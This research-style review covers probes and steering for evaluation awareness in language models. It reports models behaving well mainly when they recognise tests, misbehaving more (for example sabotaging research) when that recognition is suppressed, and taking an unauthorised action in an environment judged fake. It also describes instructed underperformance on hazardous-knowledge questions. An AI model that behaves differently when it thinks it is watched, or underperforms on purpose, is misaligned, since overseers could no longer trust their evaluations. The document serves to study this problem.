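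Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the outputs of six open models with what their activations encode. They used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, in which one prompt mentions a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and computed the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt. At the best layer, this direction distinguished prompts in the honesty test MASK from real chat prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

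They then collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and a judge scored each reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's did not exceed 0.19 at any layer. In four of the six models, the probe's peak correlation was below the peak for random directions.

The correlations are low partly because nonzero scores are rare. In Olmo 3 32B, 6.1% of replies had one, so even a probe that ranked all of those replies above the rest would have a correlation of only about 0.41. In Nemotron 49B, only 0.17% did, which lowers the limit to about 0.07. Comparing the probe with random directions is more informative because the same limit applies to both.

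### Probes that respond to format

Nguyen and colleagues built their main probe for Llama 3.3 70B from yes-or-no questions about whether the model was being evaluated. The probe was the difference between the average activations at the letters for the two answers. They tested it on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which contains prompts labelled as testing or deployment. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned a meaningful feature rather than a spurious one.

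Length and special characters were weak controls. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that a classifier based on word counts separates the same dataset with an AUROC of 0.993. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real requests, so words like "choices" are common in the test prompts and words like "write" are common in the deployment prompts. A high score on this dataset therefore can't show whether a probe responds to testing or to format.

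Noël also made directions with no consistent meaning by randomly reversing the difference within each training pair. On four Qwen models that another study had tested, the scores of these directions were 70–116% as far from chance as those of the published directions. This is partly because researchers usually report the best-scoring layer, and the more layers a model has, the more likely it is that a meaningless direction can score well at one of them by luck.

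Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format separately from context in Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from chat requests of matched length. A second probe also trained on conversational test items and on chat requests that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often each probe answered "evaluation":

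| Prompts | Format | Ordinary probe | Format-balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Free | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | Free | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe's output depended almost entirely on prompt format, specifically the benchmark layout rather than the tone. Rewriting the chat requests in a formal academic tone without that layout barely changed the output.

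The second probe's success is less convincing. Its training and test prompts came from the same sources, and all the deployment prompts came from one collection of chats. The opening line of a dialogue also contains little to suggest that it is part of a test. A probe that labels every such line "evaluation" has more likely learned to recognise the source than to detect the model's representation of its situation.

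### Different wordings, different directions

Even with the format fixed, the direction depends heavily on the wording that tells the model whether it is being tested. Noël wrote six wordings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as deployment, then paired them around identical task text to get 36 directions per model. Directions from the same pair of wordings, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

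This helps explain a disagreement about whether the probe's signal grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it does, following a power law across four model families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such pattern within families. In Qwen 2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion.

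Noël could make the score rise or fall with model size across four Qwen 2.5 models just by changing the wording. The correlation between score and size was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. Correcting for the choice of the best layer lowered the power-law study's correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56, but Noël could not test whether it depended on wording.

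A model may conclude that it is being tested because it sees four lettered options, so format isn't always a nuisance. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited formatting or artificial-looking details in over 90% of their explanations. For models of around 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and most of the other explanations mentioned the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but if they are roughly right, a dataset in which every prompt has the same format would give a small model little basis for telling tests from real use.

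### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues dealt with the missing labels by training a model to supply them. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. They then used the sign as a label for each prompt.

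They tested ten probes at several token positions, all built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. The best position was just before the model began to reason. These are some of the AUROCs there for predicting the sign:

| Prompts | Difference of means from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs | Difference of means from reasoning that mentions tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real chats (WildChat) | 0.477 | 0.794 |
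| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

The first column of scores is for the kind of direction that Heidari and colleagues used. Its one high score is misleading because the BBH prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The second direction was the best of the ten, with a median of 0.661. The best of 22 readings from another method, which translates activations into likely words, had a median of 0.717 but was also near chance on Triggers.

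The sign is an imperfect label. It appeared on 99.7% of prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It correlated with the original model's remarks that a prompt looked like a test question, but not with its remarks that someone might be testing its intentions. A direction that correctly detected the second kind of awareness would therefore still score badly here.

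But the sign depends on more than format. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate on the same MMLU questions fell from 99.7% to 0.1%. The model may have changed its view of the situation, or it may simply have gone along with the system prompt.

### What happens when researchers suppress the directions

As with other concepts, a direction that detects evaluation awareness poorly may still influence it. Steering along the 16-pair direction raised the rate of section signs on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. Heidari and colleagues found that steering towards evaluation raised the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the models where it worked. Donnelly and colleagues report that Hua and colleagues trained a model to write Python type hints only during evaluations, and that steering it towards deployment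 made it write them less often.

Nguyen and colleagues had less success. They told Llama to do badly on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, then tried to recover the lost accuracy by steering. Their probes recovered less than 5% of it, while a sentence in the prompt saying that the model was deployed recovered 83%. Features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but guessing at random among the four options would give 25% accuracy, which is a 22% recovery. A control feature for Japanese emoticons also recovered 22%.

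The most consequential experiments are Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. It mentioned being tested in more than 80% of them and misbehaved in none. To find out whether the first fact explained the second, Anthropic suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the activations at the last token of two prompts:

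- a fictional scenario or a real one
- a hypothetical situation or the current one
- an AI undergoing testing or having a conversation
- a statement that the AI is undergoing testing, or no statement

Suppressing any of the 14 features made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also caused misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% without any intervention. Ten random features from the same autoencoder, when suppressed, reduced the mentions by less and caused no misbehaviour, so a strong disturbance alone does not explain the result.

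In that control, Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the other autoencoder features, but the four prompt directions varied in length and had no matched random directions of their own. Each of the four also came from a single pair of prompts, and Noël's results suggest that different wording could have produced quite a different direction.

Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests.

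Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and on Claude Mythos Preview in April. For Opus 4.6, it found "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to the system card as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

A direction for evaluation awareness might also overlap with one that controls behaviour directly. Anthropic considered this unlikely because its prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct, but the directions could overlap without any such mention. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied neurons whose activity changes when a reasoning model mentions a test. Suppressing these neurons made the model refuse less, even in replies that never mentioned a test. When they stopped the intervention from changing activations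 along the refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals came back. Some apparent effects of evaluation awareness may therefore be direct effects on refusal.

### Tests, fiction and hypotheticals

Anthropic's 14 directions cover several different ideas, including whether a prompt is a test and whether it is fiction. A prompt can be one without the other, as with an exam question or a request for help with a novel, but the scenarios Anthropic used are both.

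These differences matter because they could push behaviour in opposite directions. A model that thinks someone is grading it has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks the scenario isn't real may see no harm in misbehaving. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness changed how readily models complied with harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues note that the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

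There are signs of both in Anthropic's models. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the "fictional" prompt direction made several kinds of misbehaviour more common, so treating a scenario as fiction seems to have restrained the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the reverse. Anthropic examined transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model, using a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. In some cases, the model took an unauthorised action even though the descriptions indicated that it thought the environment was fake. In others, the descriptions indicated that it thought it was being evaluated, but it never mentioned this and behaved well. No independent labels confirm the descriptions, and the flagged transcripts can't show how common either pattern is.

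A direction built from "evaluation" minus "deployment" may partly represent being in use, because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model. Donnelly and colleagues found that telling their model it was deployed lowered the rate of section signs on MMLU only from 99.7% to 98.3%, whereas telling it that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated them.

Telling a model that it is being tested can also differ from having it recognise a test. The sentence "You are talking to an AI evaluator" puts the idea of evaluation into the prompt. A direction computed from it could represent the topic of evaluation, and would then also be active when a user asks for help designing an exam.

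### A format-matched design

None of these studies used contrastive PCA or the ratio method, although several call their prompt pairs "contrastive". The most similar method is Devbunova's format-balanced probe, which needs a label for every prompt.

The missing labels are a good reason to try contrastive PCA, which doesn't require them. Suppose every prompt is a multiple-choice question with four options. The target would be a set of these questions, about half of which the model takes for tests. The background would be questions from ordinary use that the model doesn't take for tests, such as a student checking homework or a company asking it to sort a complaint into one of four categories. Both sets should have the same spread of lengths and topics, and the same tools if the prompts involve any. Since all the prompts share one format, centring removes it.

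The model must still recognise a test from some cue, such as an invented name or a suspiciously neat dilemma. Because these cues correlate with recognition in the target data, the ordinary-use data should include them too. Even then, the correlation in the target data would remain, as it did with weapons and refusal.

The answer is to find prompts that contain the cues but that the model does not take for tests. The system prompts in Donnelly and colleagues' study suggest how to make them. On one set of multiple-choice safety questions, their model added the section sign 18.9% of the time, and never after a statement that this was not an evaluation. We could use such a statement as follows:

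1. Run every target question with and without the statement, and subtract one activation from the other. The question, its format and its cues should largely cancel.
2. Do the same for the background questions, which the model does not take for tests either way.
3. Run contrastive PCA on the two sets of differences, centring each on its own mean.

Let s be the change in activation caused by removing the statement, and a the shift that comes with recognising a test. The differences are then s + a for target questions that the model recognises as tests, and s for all the others. Centring removes the average of s. If s varies equally in both sets and has nothing to do with recognition, subtraction at α = 1 removes the rest of it and leaves

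A − B = p(1 − p)aaᵀ

where p is the share of target questions that the model takes for tests. With p = 0.189 the factor is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for an even split, so the safety questions would be usable as they are.

To see what each step adds, suppose that prompts the model takes for tests differ from the others by 6 along a format axis, 3 along a cue axis and 2 along a recognition axis. The contrastive rows use an even split and α = 1.

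| Comparison | Cosine with the recognition axis |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks and chats, difference of means | 0.29 |
| One format, difference of means | 0.55 |
| One format, contrastive PCA with cues in the background | 0.81 |
| One format, contrastive PCA on differences from the statement | 1.00 |

The last figure depends on the assumptions about *s*, which real activations will not meet exactly. Because the statement mentions evaluation, it may affect a model differently if the model already suspects a test. Researchers should repeat the analysis with several wordings and check that the directions agree. A more basic worry is that a capable model may not believe the statement, in which case the differences will not contain *a*.

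The model trained by Donnelly and colleagues would be the natural one to try first, because researchers could check the result against the section sign without using the sign to produce it. They could also compare contrastive PCA with a simpler method, which averages the differences over the questions the model marked and subtracts the average over those it did not. Under the same assumptions, the simpler method recovers a exactly, so contrastive PCA has an advantage only in models that do not label the tests they recognise.

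A direction found this way should beat the median AUROCs of 0.661 and 0.717 on new kinds of prompts, with BBH left out because of its first words. A steering test would need to use random directions of the same length as a control, and to check whether the direction found changes refusals when the model's representation of the situation stays the same.
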